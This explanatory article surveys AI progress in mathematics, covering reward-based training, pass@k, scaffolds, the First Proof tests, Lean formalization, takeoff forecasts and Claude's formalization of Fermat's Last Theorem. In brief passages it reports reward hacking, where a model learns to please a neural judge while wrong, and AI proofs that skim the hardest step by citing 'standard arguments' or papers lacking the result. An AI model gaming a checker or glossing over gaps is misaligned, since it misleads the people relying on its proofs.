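# Fast and Slow Progress in AI Mathematics, and Why Ability Is Uneven Across Subfields

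## How AI systems do mathematics

AI systems now work on mathematics ranging from school exercises to problems that have been open for decades. Some forecasters expect AI to overtake human mathematicians in most kinds of research within a few years or less. Others expect gains spread over many years, with people still ahead in some of the work for much of that time. Forecasters also disagree about whether the change will reach all of mathematics at once, because a system that is strong in one branch can be weak in another that looks no harder to a person. To follow these arguments, a reader needs to know how the systems produce answers, what tasks people give them, and how people check the answers.

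### From predicting text to reasoning

Nearly all of these systems are built on a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the model as a function that takes any sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Because each draw is random, two runs on the same problem can follow different steps and reach different answers.

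A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results instead of giving it examples to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simple version. The model receives a mathematics problem with a known answer and must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box. A short rule compares the two answers and gives a reward if they match, with a further reward for keeping to the required format. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the rewarded text more likely. The rule does not check the working, but the model's responses still grew longer during training.

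The method requires answers that a rule can check. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks, because the model being trained can learn to produce text that such a judge scores highly even when it is wrong, a failure known as reward hacking. A written proof has no boxed final answer to compare, so this simplest form of the training cannot be applied to it directly. Even when the answer is a number, a faulty argument that happens to reach the right one earns the full reward.

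### One attempt and many

If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula that *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses. Researchers call this chance pass@k. With p at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and fifty give more than 99%. A report that a model "solved" a problem therefore means little unless the reader knows k.

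The score on a set of problems is an average, and the choice of k can change which of two systems scores higher. If one system always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, and another solves every problem one time in ten, they score 50% and 10% on a single attempt, but 50% and close to 100% on a hundred attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards (RLVR), recommends reporting the full curve from 1 to 256 attempts, because training can raise a single model's first-attempt score while shrinking the set of problems it solves at all.

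Extra attempts help only if there is a way to pick out a correct one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures how much is lost in selection as pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) minus the success rate after selection. A perfect checker reduces this gap to zero. Without a checker, systems can take a majority vote, a method that *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Voting suits numerical answers, because separate attempts can reach the same number. It is hard to see how it would work for proofs, since two correct proofs may not share a single sentence.

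### The software around the model

A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes, try many times and check its own work. (Many authors call this a "harness", and call the model and harness together an "agent".) The model and scaffold work in a loop. The model writes a request in a set format, for example for a literature search. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues writing. The model has access only to that text, so much of the scaffold's job is selecting what goes into it.

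Rethlas, an open-source scaffold that Liu describes, uses one copy of a model to write a proof and another to check it. The first keeps its notes, including failed routes, from round to round. The second reads each draft without any memory of how it was written and lists errors and gaps. The loop ends when the checker finds none. Rethlas also blocks literature search in odd-numbered rounds and allows it in even ones, to balance independent thinking with reading. On one algebra question, by Liu's account, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas gave a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu helped build the systems he compares and presents selected cases, so this shows that a scaffold can matter but not how often it does. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) provides outside support for the general point, reporting that a similar cycle of checking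 and repair raised several companies' models well above their unaided level on olympiad problems.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four systems on ten unpublished research problems and concluded that academic teams can build scaffolds that improve on the models inside them, but at substantial expense. A score therefore reflects the model, the scaffold and the budget together. Systems are best compared in a fixed-budget run, where each gets the same problems, tools and spending limit. The First Proof test came close by giving every system the same problems and a 24-hour limit, but it did not cap tokens.

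People can also be part of the system, which makes it hard to say who solved the problem. A solution is autonomous if people supplied the problem statement but no mathematical idea. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a solution meets this standard. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. For a while, people mistakenly thought that one of Aristotle's outputs had built on a human observation. They agreed that the solution was autonomous after this mistake was corrected, partly on the word of Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. The First Proof organisers avoided this difficulty by running every system themselves, with no interaction after the problems were entered.

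### The ladder of tasks

The easiest problems that still matter to forecasters are contest problems, such as those set for secondary-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The syllabus is fixed, every problem has a solution, and AI systems can train on a large archive of past papers. Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years, as the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out (quoted in Willison, 2025). Somewhat harder are specially written problems such as those in FrontierMath, a collection by the research group Epoch AI. These take specialists hours or days, but they are still designed to have answers, which the problem writers know.

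The next kind of problem is a lemma from a working paper, a smaller statement that a mathematician proves on the way to a main result. For the original *First Proof* test, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas, which they had solved in about five pages or less. They had not yet published the answers, so systems could not find them online. However, a person had already done much of the work by identifying the lemma and stating it precisely. Abouzaid and colleagues say that isolating such lemmas takes significant effort, and that the main results of the larger papers were beyond the systems of the time.

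Nobody knows the answer to an open problem. The statement may be false, its proof may need a method that does not exist yet, or it may be undecidable from the usual axioms. Open problems vary widely in difficulty. Generations of specialists have failed to solve some, and others are open mainly because few capable people have worked on them. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) separates FrontierMath's Tiers 1–4, which have known answers, from its Open Problems, which do not. A headline about "FrontierMath" may refer to either.

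The top rung is theory building, which means inventing the definitions, objects and conjectures that organise a subject. Abouzaid and colleagues illustrate it with the Poincaré conjecture, a famous question about three-dimensional shapes. Before Grigori Perelman could settle it, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent equations for how such objects change. AI systems' success or failure at theory building is much less well documented than their success on the lower rungs. The organisers of First Proof wrote in June 2026 that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures or useful frameworks.

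### Numbers, written proofs and formal proofs

Some answers are hard to find and easy to check. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for any n above 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. Four fifth powers, for example, should never add up to a fifth power. The conjecture stood until 1966, when Lander and Parkin, in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, published this:

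27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Their paper is two sentences long. It reports the smallest example, which they found by a direct search on a CDC 6600, the most powerful computer of its day. There are about 18 million ways to choose four whole numbers below 144, too many to search by hand. But checking the result takes only a few minutes with pencil and paper, and both sides come to 61,917,364,224. The person checking doesn't need to know how the numbers were found or trust whoever found them. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath also rely on answers that are easy to check, asking for a number or a short formula that a program can mark.

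A counterexample could do this because Euler's claim was false. If it had been true, arithmetic alone could not have proved it, because there are infinitely many cases to rule out. Fermat's last theorem is the related claim that two nth powers never add up to another nth power for n above 2. It is true, and the accepted proof fills about 130 pages over two papers, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. A written proof is an argument in ordinary language and symbols that takes a reader from accepted facts to the claim. At research level, only specialists in the area can judge a proof, and they can be wrong.

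The second batch of First Proof shows how much labour it takes to check AI proofs. Four systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems, and the organisers recruited 30 expert referees to read them, with two or three on each solution and the identities of the systems hidden. The referees sorted the solutions into four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected, instead of marking them right or wrong, because many flawed proofs are repairable. They also found that the solutions often covered routine steps in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest one, with an appeal to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the result. This makes AI proofs awkward to read, and a non-specialist would be likely to miss the gap.

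A computer can check a formal proof, so mathematicians don't have to trust a human reader to do it. The proof's author writes the definitions, the statement and every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. Because the check is mechanical, people can split a large proof into pieces, work on them separately and reassemble them with confidence, as Hartnett points out in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. The drawback has been the labour of translating proofs into such a language, which AI systems have begun to take over in a process called autoformalization. Writing a proof and formalizing it are separate skills. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a project in which Google's Gemini wrote a proof about a model of plasma, and Anthropic's Claude did most of the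 work of turning it into about 10,000 lines of Lean.

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person must still judge whether that statement means the same as the question people had in mind. Liu records a dispute over this for one AI proof about fluid equations, whose Lean file ran to about 230,000 lines. A formal proof also doesn't have to be readable. Aristotle's solution to Erdős's problem was written in Lean, and others had to write it up so that mathematicians could see why it worked.

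### The branches of mathematics

Five branches of mathematics come up repeatedly in the record. Combinatorics is the study of counting and arranging separate objects, such as the possible orders of a deck of cards. Discrete geometry is the study of how points, lines and shapes can be placed in space, for instance how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Analysis deals with continuous change and limits, and includes the equations for fluid flow and the spread of heat. Number theory, which includes Euler's conjecture, is the study of whole numbers, above all the primes. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes algebraic geometry as the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. The branches overlap. Structures within card shuffles that interest combinatorialists also turn up in algebraic geometry, and tools from one branch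 can solve problems in another.

### From school mathematics to open problems

For several years, only a few specialists used AI in research mathematics, applying machine learning to search for patterns and unusual constructions. Then in July 2025, general-purpose language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and mathematicians who had dismissed such models began to try them, often as conversation partners that made mistakes. Proofs of minor open problems from Erdős's lists followed in January 2026, and solutions to some of the First Proof lemmas in February. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős in discrete geometry. By November, Liu was listing claims about some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, some of which had not yet been independently checked.

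## What is meant by fast and slow progress

AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and OpenAI disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős in May 2026. Mathematicians who accept this record still disagree about whether progress is fast, partly because they mean different things by the word. Some mean that AI will overtake mathematicians soon. Others mean that its ability will jump suddenly rather than climb gradually, or that it will overtake the specialists in every subfield at about the same time. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

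A Fast world is one in which AI goes from useful assistant to better than human experts across most mathematical research within a few years or less. In a Slow world, AI improves over many years, and humans stay ahead in some kinds of mathematical work for much of that time. Many mathematicians already use AI as an assistant, so in a Fast world it would overtake human experts soon. That could happen through rapid, continuous improvement or through a sudden jump.

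### Date, shape and spread

On a hypothetical test of research ability, the best human experts score 100. If AI scores 80 in 2026 and gains 10 points a year, it catches up early and smoothly, in 2028. Suppose instead that it scores 60 in 2026 and gains one point a year until 2045, when it reaches 79. If a better training method then raises its score to 105 in 2046, it overtakes the experts late and suddenly. In that case, a forecast of slow progress made in 2026 would have been right through 2045 but badly wrong in 2046.

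Both examples treat mathematics as a single skill. In practice AI systems have a jagged profile, meaning they are very good at some tasks and poor at others that look equally hard to people. AI might improve smoothly in every subfield but pass the experts in combinatorics in 2027, in number theory in 2032 and in algebraic geometry in 2045. There would then be no single date on which AI passed mathematicians. A forecaster who gives one date must mean the date for the first subfield, the last, or some kind of average, and in this example the first and last are eighteen years apart.

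An average can also rise steadily when progress in each subfield is sudden. If AI's score jumps from 0 to 100 in a different subfield each year for ten years, the average across the ten subfields rises by 10 points a year. Specialists in each subfield would see AI overtake them suddenly, while a funding agency that tracked only the average would see steady progress.

Forecasts about AI in general have the same problem. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat what AI can do, how quickly people adopt it and how abruptly its ability grows as separate disputes. (By its own account, this RAND report was drafted mostly by language models, with people directing and checking.) They cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation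 of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Someone might describe either event as "AI overtaking people", though the dates are 69 years apart. They add that even people who share the same definitions and data often still reach very different conclusions.

### Measuring a jump

To say that a gain was abrupt, one needs to know what would have happened without it. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, dealt with this when they searched the history of technology for sudden advances. They extended the earlier trend to the date of an advance and asked how many years of progress, at the old rate, had arrived at once. For a trend that follows a straight line, the calculation is

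size of jump in years = (actual value − value the trend predicts) ÷ (old gain per year)

Suppose the best AI score on a set of problems rises by 2 points a year, from 30 in 2020 to 40 in 2025. At that rate, the best score in 2026 would be 42. If a new system scores 62 that year, it is 20 points above the trend. This is a ten-year jump, because at 2 points a year AI would not have reached 62 until 2036.

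The same 20 points would be only a two-year jump on a score that had been rising by 10 points a year. So the faster a field is already moving, the larger a gain has to be to count as a jump. Many impressive results in AI mathematics could therefore be part of fast, steady progress.

The calculation needs logarithms when a quantity grows by a percentage each year instead of a fixed amount, as the size of ships did. If a quantity has been growing by 10% a year and reaches twice the predicted level, the jump equals log 2 ÷ log 1.1, or about seven years of growth at the earlier rate. The choice between linear and percentage growth can change the answer, and so can the choice of starting year. If there are only one or two earlier readings, there is no trend to extend, so the measure cannot be used.

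The formula does not include human ability. The system that scored 62 made a ten-year jump, but it may still be far below the experts. Another system could pass the experts in a year when it gained exactly the 2 points everyone expected.

Grace's team looked at 38 trends and found ten events that had produced large and robust jumps. One was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Earlier aeroplanes could not make the crossing, so they had no effect on the record for the fastest crossing, and the first aeroplane that could make it was much faster than any ship. The team had sought out trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so ten in 38 is not an estimate of how common jumps are. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, later tried to count them without that selection and got a rate of 24%.

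Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. One of his reasons, which applies equally to mathematics, is that a jump exactly when AI reaches human level is a more specific event than a jump somewhere along the curve, so it should be less likely. But Shah was discussing AI as a whole, several years before reasoning models, and his estimate did not include his uncertainty about the reasoning behind it. It is a starting point for thinking about mathematics, and people who have studied the mathematical record closely could reasonably reach a very different estimate.

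### The debate about takeoff

Sempere and Shah joined an older argument about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made the case for a gradual takeoff in 2018. He argued that for most useful things, a slightly worse version is easier to make, so if many people are trying, somebody will make the worse version first. Competition also pushes companies to make large, easy improvements as soon as they become possible, which leaves few that could cause a sudden leap later.

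Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects a more abrupt change. He thinks AI could reach a level at which it improves itself, and then go from fairly unimpressive to far above human ability in a very short time. He also thinks Christiano gives companies too much credit. If important ideas often go unnoticed, the first group to find one could get far ahead. Christiano's answer on self-improvement is that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is excellent at it.

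Christiano expects AI progress to be gradual but not slow. He expects the economy to be growing at an extraordinary rate already in the last few years before AI reaches general human ability. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether weaker systems will have large effects before then. In mathematics, Christiano's view suggests that AI will settle minor problems before famous ones, even if only months before. In 2026, AI settled minor Erdős problems before famous ones, as a gradualist would predict, although this does not rule out a later jump.

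In January 2025, Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, drew a similar contrast for AI in general. He wrote a slow scenario and a fast one and asked which signs would tell them apart. Two readers who argued about his post agreed that their dispute came down to whether larger versions of existing systems could do most of the software engineering at an AI company, and whether cheap and very fast engineering would do much to speed up AI research.

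Neither point is about mathematics, which could progress at a different speed from other work. The title of one essay, *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, describes a future in which mathematics is in a Fast world while most other work is not.

### Stages and blanks

Kyler Siegel, a geometer at the University of Southern California, has proposed a set of stages for mathematics itself, which Yang, Mulat and Chen (2026) summarise in *Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians*. He defines mathematical superintelligence as a machine that can do essentially any part of mathematics, including research, clearly better than any human being. He then divides it into two types:

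- Type 1: humans < AI < humans + AI
- Type 2: humans < AI = humans + AI

With type 1, AI is better than any person, but a person working with AI is better than AI alone. With type 2, a person's help does not improve the AI's results.

A person can improve on the work of a machine that is better at everything if the two make different mistakes. If an AI system finds 90 of the 100 errors in a stack of proofs and a human referee finds only 50, the referee may still catch a few of the ten that the system missed. Type 2 begins when the referee can no longer catch any errors that the system misses.

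Siegel expects three epochs. In Epoch I, AI is a powerful tool that speeds up reading, computation and the search for connections between subfields. In Epoch II, AI does much of the technical work and mathematicians resemble project managers. They might give the system a roughly stated lemma and get back a precise statement with a proof, or give it high-level guidance and get back a full paper. In Epoch III, which is type 2 superintelligence, AI carries out long research programmes with little or no human guidance.

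The scheme separates two situations that the phrase "better than mathematicians" could describe, and anyone choosing a career would want to know which one a forecaster means. But it puts the epochs in order without dating them, and Siegel's definition covers essentially all of mathematics at once, so an AI system that was unbeatable in combinatorics but poor at algebraic geometry would not qualify. His examples of Epoch II also seem to require less than the definition does. A system could write a full paper from high-level guidance without being better than every living mathematician, so two people who accept the scheme could disagree about whether Epoch II has already begun.

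A more flexible approach is to give forecasters a template with blanks to fill in. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) offers one, which Tao calls the AI Capability Conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that some AI tools will soon be able to do some research-level tasks in some fields, at some cost, with some amount of human supervision, some success rate and some standard of quality. Each "some" is a blank, and the conjecture is weaker or stronger depending on how the blanks are filled. Tao writes that mathematicians can carry on much as before if even the weak versions are false, but will find it very hard to keep their present culture and practices if the strongest are true.

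One fairly weak version is already true. In the second First Proof test, at least one of the four systems produced a passing solution to seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. A solution passed if the referees found it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Tao singles out this test because he distrusts most of the other public evidence. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often fill in only the task in the template, without disclosing the number of attempts, the computing cost or the amount of human help.

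The template is also useful for comparing forecasts. Jacob Tsimerman, a Canadian mathematician, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 for work in number theory and algebraic geometry. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicts that within two years AI will do mathematics better than mathematicians. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the same ceremony, expects much slower change. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he thinks mathematicians will keep supplying new theories, ideas and frameworks while AI handles some of the technical details. He says mathematicians will redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI gets stronger.

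| Blank in Tao's template | Tsimerman's forecast | Deng's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| When | By July 2028 | No date |
| Tasks | What professional mathematicians currently do | Technical details, a category that grows as AI improves |
| Fields | Not stated, but apparently all | Not stated, but apparently all |
| Human supervision | Not stated | Mathematicians supply the theories, ideas and frameworks |
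| Success rate and quality | Better than mathematicians | Not stated |
| Cost | Not stated | Not stated |

Tsimerman's forecast is easier to test because it has a date, but he does not say whether he expects Siegel's type 1 or type 2. A system that did better work than mathematicians at a thousand times the cost would fulfil his forecast without putting anyone out of a job. Deng's forecast is harder to refute because mathematicians can reclassify any task AI takes over as technical, so it fails only when nothing is left for humans to do. Deng could reply that mathematics has always adapted to machines this way. Jordan Ellenberg made the same argument in 2014, noting that many calculations that once counted as research no longer do, and that mathematicians had stayed just ahead of the computers.

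*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* is more specific than either medallist. It defines "vastly superhuman" AI as a system that takes a mathematical problem and returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, if a human mathematician could have found an informal version in about ten years. The essay itself calls the idea of such a strong system completely wild. But somebody still has to choose the problem, so a system could meet this definition without ever asking an interesting question, and would then fall short of Siegel's superintelligence.

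### Tsimerman and Litt

Tsimerman has acted on his forecast. He no longer takes graduate students, because he worries that they would be preparing for a career that may not exist. On the day he received the medal, he announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. In August he helped organise a meeting there of about 40 mathematicians. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they met to discuss teaching and research on the assumption that AI will eventually become "robustly superhuman" at research mathematics. Tsimerman said that mathematicians had no consensus about what they wanted.

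His new employer benefits when people believe that its products will soon outdo experts, which is a reason for some caution about his view. But he had made sacrifices to reorganise his working life around that view, which people do not usually do unless they take it seriously.

Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who stressed how much longer research takes than contest problems, has a reputation as a sceptic of AI hype, and he and Tsimerman have debated the subject in writing on X. Their forecasts are still fairly close. Tsimerman expects AI to pass mathematicians by 2028. In a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt says that he has slowly moved his timelines forward. He had bet that AI would not, by 2030, be writing papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts, and he now expects to lose.

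But around the same time, Litt said that in five years he expected to be doing the best work of his life, because he would have such good tools. The two statements are consistent if AI reaches only type 1 in those years. AI could then write excellent papers unaided, and Litt could write better ones with its help.

The larger disagreement is about how evenly AI's ability will spread across mathematics. In an interview with Epoch AI, Litt argued that it could stay jagged for a long time. By September 2026 he was calling some AI results impressive, including the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. But in *Daniel Litt: The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (Li and Litt, 2026), he maintains that current models are still weak at intuition, identifying the right questions and theory building.

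Others saw the same gap that summer. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* notes that no AI had developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. In August, after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten major open problems, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). OpenAI has an incentive to advertise such abilities, so his statement is good evidence that Astra lacked them at the time.

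Tsimerman doesn't think the gap will last. He told Understanding AI that people once said AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and later that it could do contest problems but would never do research. In his exchange with Litt, he also said that people who build theories have to solve problems along the way. If so, a machine that is better at solving problems already has some of the ability needed to build theories. Tsimerman has built theory himself. With two colleagues, he developed a framework that lets mathematicians show that certain spaces have a hidden algebraic structure, and his doctoral adviser, Peter Sarnak, describes him as both a problem solver and a theory builder.

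The history Tsimerman cites is a good reason to distrust anyone who says "never", but it is weaker evidence about the next two years. For both contest problems and First Proof lemmas, people gave the system a precise statement to prove, whereas a theory builder has to work out what is worth stating. Greg Burnham, who studies AI capabilities at Epoch AI, shares Tsimerman's impatience with mathematicians who judge AI only by what it can do today. But he thinks the evidence so far fits two futures equally well: AI could stall before it can produce genuinely new theories, or it could start producing them as companies continue to scale up training.

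Litt and Tsimerman would still disagree to some extent even if both knew exactly what AI was going to do. Litt has imagined a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides to explain them. He writes that a mathematician who walked in would be thrilled and would get straight to work, because the job is to understand the answers. Tsimerman loves solving hard problems and being the first to solve them. Litt's library would offer very little to people who enjoy mathematics for that reason, and Tsimerman warned in his first post on X, in May 2026, that many of them might not want to do mathematics any more if AI takes problem solving away.

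## Whether automatic checking lets mathematics run ahead

Mathematics differs from most other work in that a computer can easily check a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find. In 2025 Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, used this difference to argue for a Fast world. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, he wrote that AI could become vastly superhuman at mathematics within four to eight years while still doing worse than people at most white-collar jobs. Other people expect a Fast world because they think AI will speed up AI research, which would improve its mathematics along with everything else. Hilton set that possibility aside in his argument.

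### Hilton's argument

Hilton's first premise is that AI learns fastest where a program can easily score its attempts. The rules of a board game determine who has won, and researchers needed relatively little effort to build systems that beat the best human players. AI seemed to be making similar progress in mathematics. In four years it had gone from struggling with primary-school problems to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Hilton attributes much of this to training on problems with checkable answers. Decisions about running a small business take longer to score, and AI has improved more slowly at that kind of work.

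The second premise is that checking can continue past the limits of human ability. A fixed collection of problems that people have solved will not take a system far beyond people, because the system will eventually solve them all. It then needs new problems and a way to check solutions that no person could have produced. Hilton thinks a program that generates problems and reliable translation from ordinary mathematical language into a formal one would be enough, given sufficient scale. The problems would have to be varied enough to cover the mathematics people care about and finely graded in difficulty. In 2025 he thought companies could build both the generator and the translator without enormous expense.

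Most other work lacks these advantages, so Hilton concludes that mathematics can run ahead of it. To train AI on long, loosely defined jobs, companies may have to collect slow and expensive feedback from the real world, and he finds a lag of two to five years or more quite plausible. He also made a rough check using revenue. AI companies were then earning about 0.01% of world GDP. If that share grew tenfold in four years, as OpenAI's projections implied, and tenfold again in the next four, it would still be only about 1% in 2033. As he says, revenue leaves out much of the value that AI creates.

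Hilton expects fast and fairly continuous progress rather than a Jump, with local breakthroughs or slowdowns lasting a year or two. A slowdown could come when systems have learned what they can from human-written problems.

The comparison with board games is imperfect because automatic checking doesn't ensure that problems are of suitable difficulty. A Go program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it wins about half its games and can learn from every one. A system working on a theorem far beyond its ability fails every time, so training has nothing to reinforce. Hilton grants that a shortage of problems of suitable difficulty can hold a system back, but he thinks this is easier to overcome than a lack of checking. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, shows how a system can overcome the shortage.

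### How AlphaProof learns from a checker

AlphaProof begins as a language model trained on code and mathematics, and then on proofs that people have written in Lean. To give it enough practice problems, DeepMind used another language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. This model produced many versions of each problem, about 80 million formal statements in all. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement. It can learn even from mistranslated problems, because they are still either true or false.

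It then searches for proofs one step at a time. A step in Lean, called a tactic, replaces the current goal with simpler ones. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, for example, one tactic could split the goal into two, one for even n and one for odd n, and the system must prove both. AlphaProof's neural network suggests tactics and estimates how far each resulting position is from a finished proof, much as a chess program suggests moves and evaluates positions. The search spends most of its time on the branches that look most promising.

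When the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, training makes the network more likely to suggest the tactics that worked. The improved network can prove statements that the earlier one could not, and these proofs become new training data without anyone having to write or read them.

If a problem is still too hard, AlphaProof generates many variants of it and trains on those. A variant might be a special case, a generalization or a statement that could serve as a step in the proof. Suppose each attempt at the original problem has a one-in-a-million chance of success. A thousand attempts would have about a 0.1% chance of producing even one proof to learn from. If AlphaProof can solve some variants one time in ten, a thousand attempts at those will produce about a hundred proofs. Training on these proofs may raise the chance of solving the original problem enough for an ordinary search to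 prove it.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A companion system solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to a silver-medal score. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, far longer than contestants get, and it solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. A mistranslation does little harm in practice problems, but at the contest it could have led AlphaProof to solve a different problem from the one set.

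### Formal and informal proof

Daniel Litt objects that arguments like Hilton's confuse mathematics with formal mathematics. Mathematicians mostly think and write in informal proofs, and AI models had done best at these too. The general-purpose models that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver, wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit and without Lean. If automatic checking were the main source of progress, one might have expected the formal systems to stay ahead.

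A reader who replied to Hilton's essay suspected that the companies had trained AI to check informal proofs more reliably. The reader saw this as an alternative to formalization, since human mathematicians have mostly improved by checking informal arguments. Hilton agreed that formalization had probably not driven the Olympiad results. But he guessed that the training still depended on known numerical answers or reference solutions, which people cannot supply for problems beyond their own ability. He also thought that machine-learning systems are less robust than people by default, so purely informal training would be open to reward hacking. He said he was not confident about this.

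How long mathematics would stay ahead of other work depends partly on whether AI needs a formal checker to surpass people. If it can do so by learning to check informal arguments, the same method might work for other tasks that are fairly easy to check, including much of software engineering, and mathematics would have only a short lead. If it needs a formal checker, mathematics could lead for longer, but only in the parts that people can state formally.

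Litt also objects that formal checking creates work, because somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the informal one. Until recently, specialists also needed months or years to translate a cutting-edge proof into formal form, according to Live Science's *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious prizes*. Early in 2026 an AI start-up announced that its agent had verified Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning proofs about how tightly spheres can fit together in higher dimensions. A much larger project followed in the summer.

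### The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, on a five-year grant. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formal proof that its Claude agents had written in 11 days. The proof contains about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool on it.

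The first attempts failed. Dozens of agents worked in parallel but soon lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of statements joined by Lean proofs. An agent could see from the tree which statements still needed a proof, and could search for earlier results instead of proving them again. One of the platform's designers, Tianyi Peng, runs a group at Columbia and is also a researcher at Anthropic, so neither institution is a neutral judge of how much the platform mattered. But the failures without it are good reason to think it mattered a lot.

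Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives enough detail to separate the contributions:

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Original proof | Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor |
| Simplified version that the agents followed | Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor |
| Existing Lean code | The Mathlib community, plus 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and one other |
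| One-line formal statement of the theorem | People at Anthropic |
| Choice of priorities | Mostly Claude, with occasional instructions from people |
| 29,511 theorems in the final proof, with their proofs | Claude agents, building on the code above |
| Checking | Lean and two external tools, then Buzzard |

Anthropic says people wrote no mathematics or Lean during the run, apart from the statement of the theorem. Their instructions were brief, such as a request to finish one of Barry Mazur's theorems soon. Anyone can recheck the proof, but the claim that people gave so little help comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude.

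The agents underestimated their speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. They had expected another step, Ribet's level lowering, to take months, and they finished it within the 11 days.

The run weakens one part of Litt's objection, because AI did nearly all the work of translating a very long proof. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that people no longer needed to write Lean code themselves. The work still takes a lot of computation. The successful run used about six billion output tokens from an internal model and produced roughly 100,000 lines of Lean for every page of the original proof. The Lean version is so long partly because the agents had to prove any earlier results that Mathlib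 lacked, whereas Wiles could cite them. Smaller projects can require far fewer resources. In a separate experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

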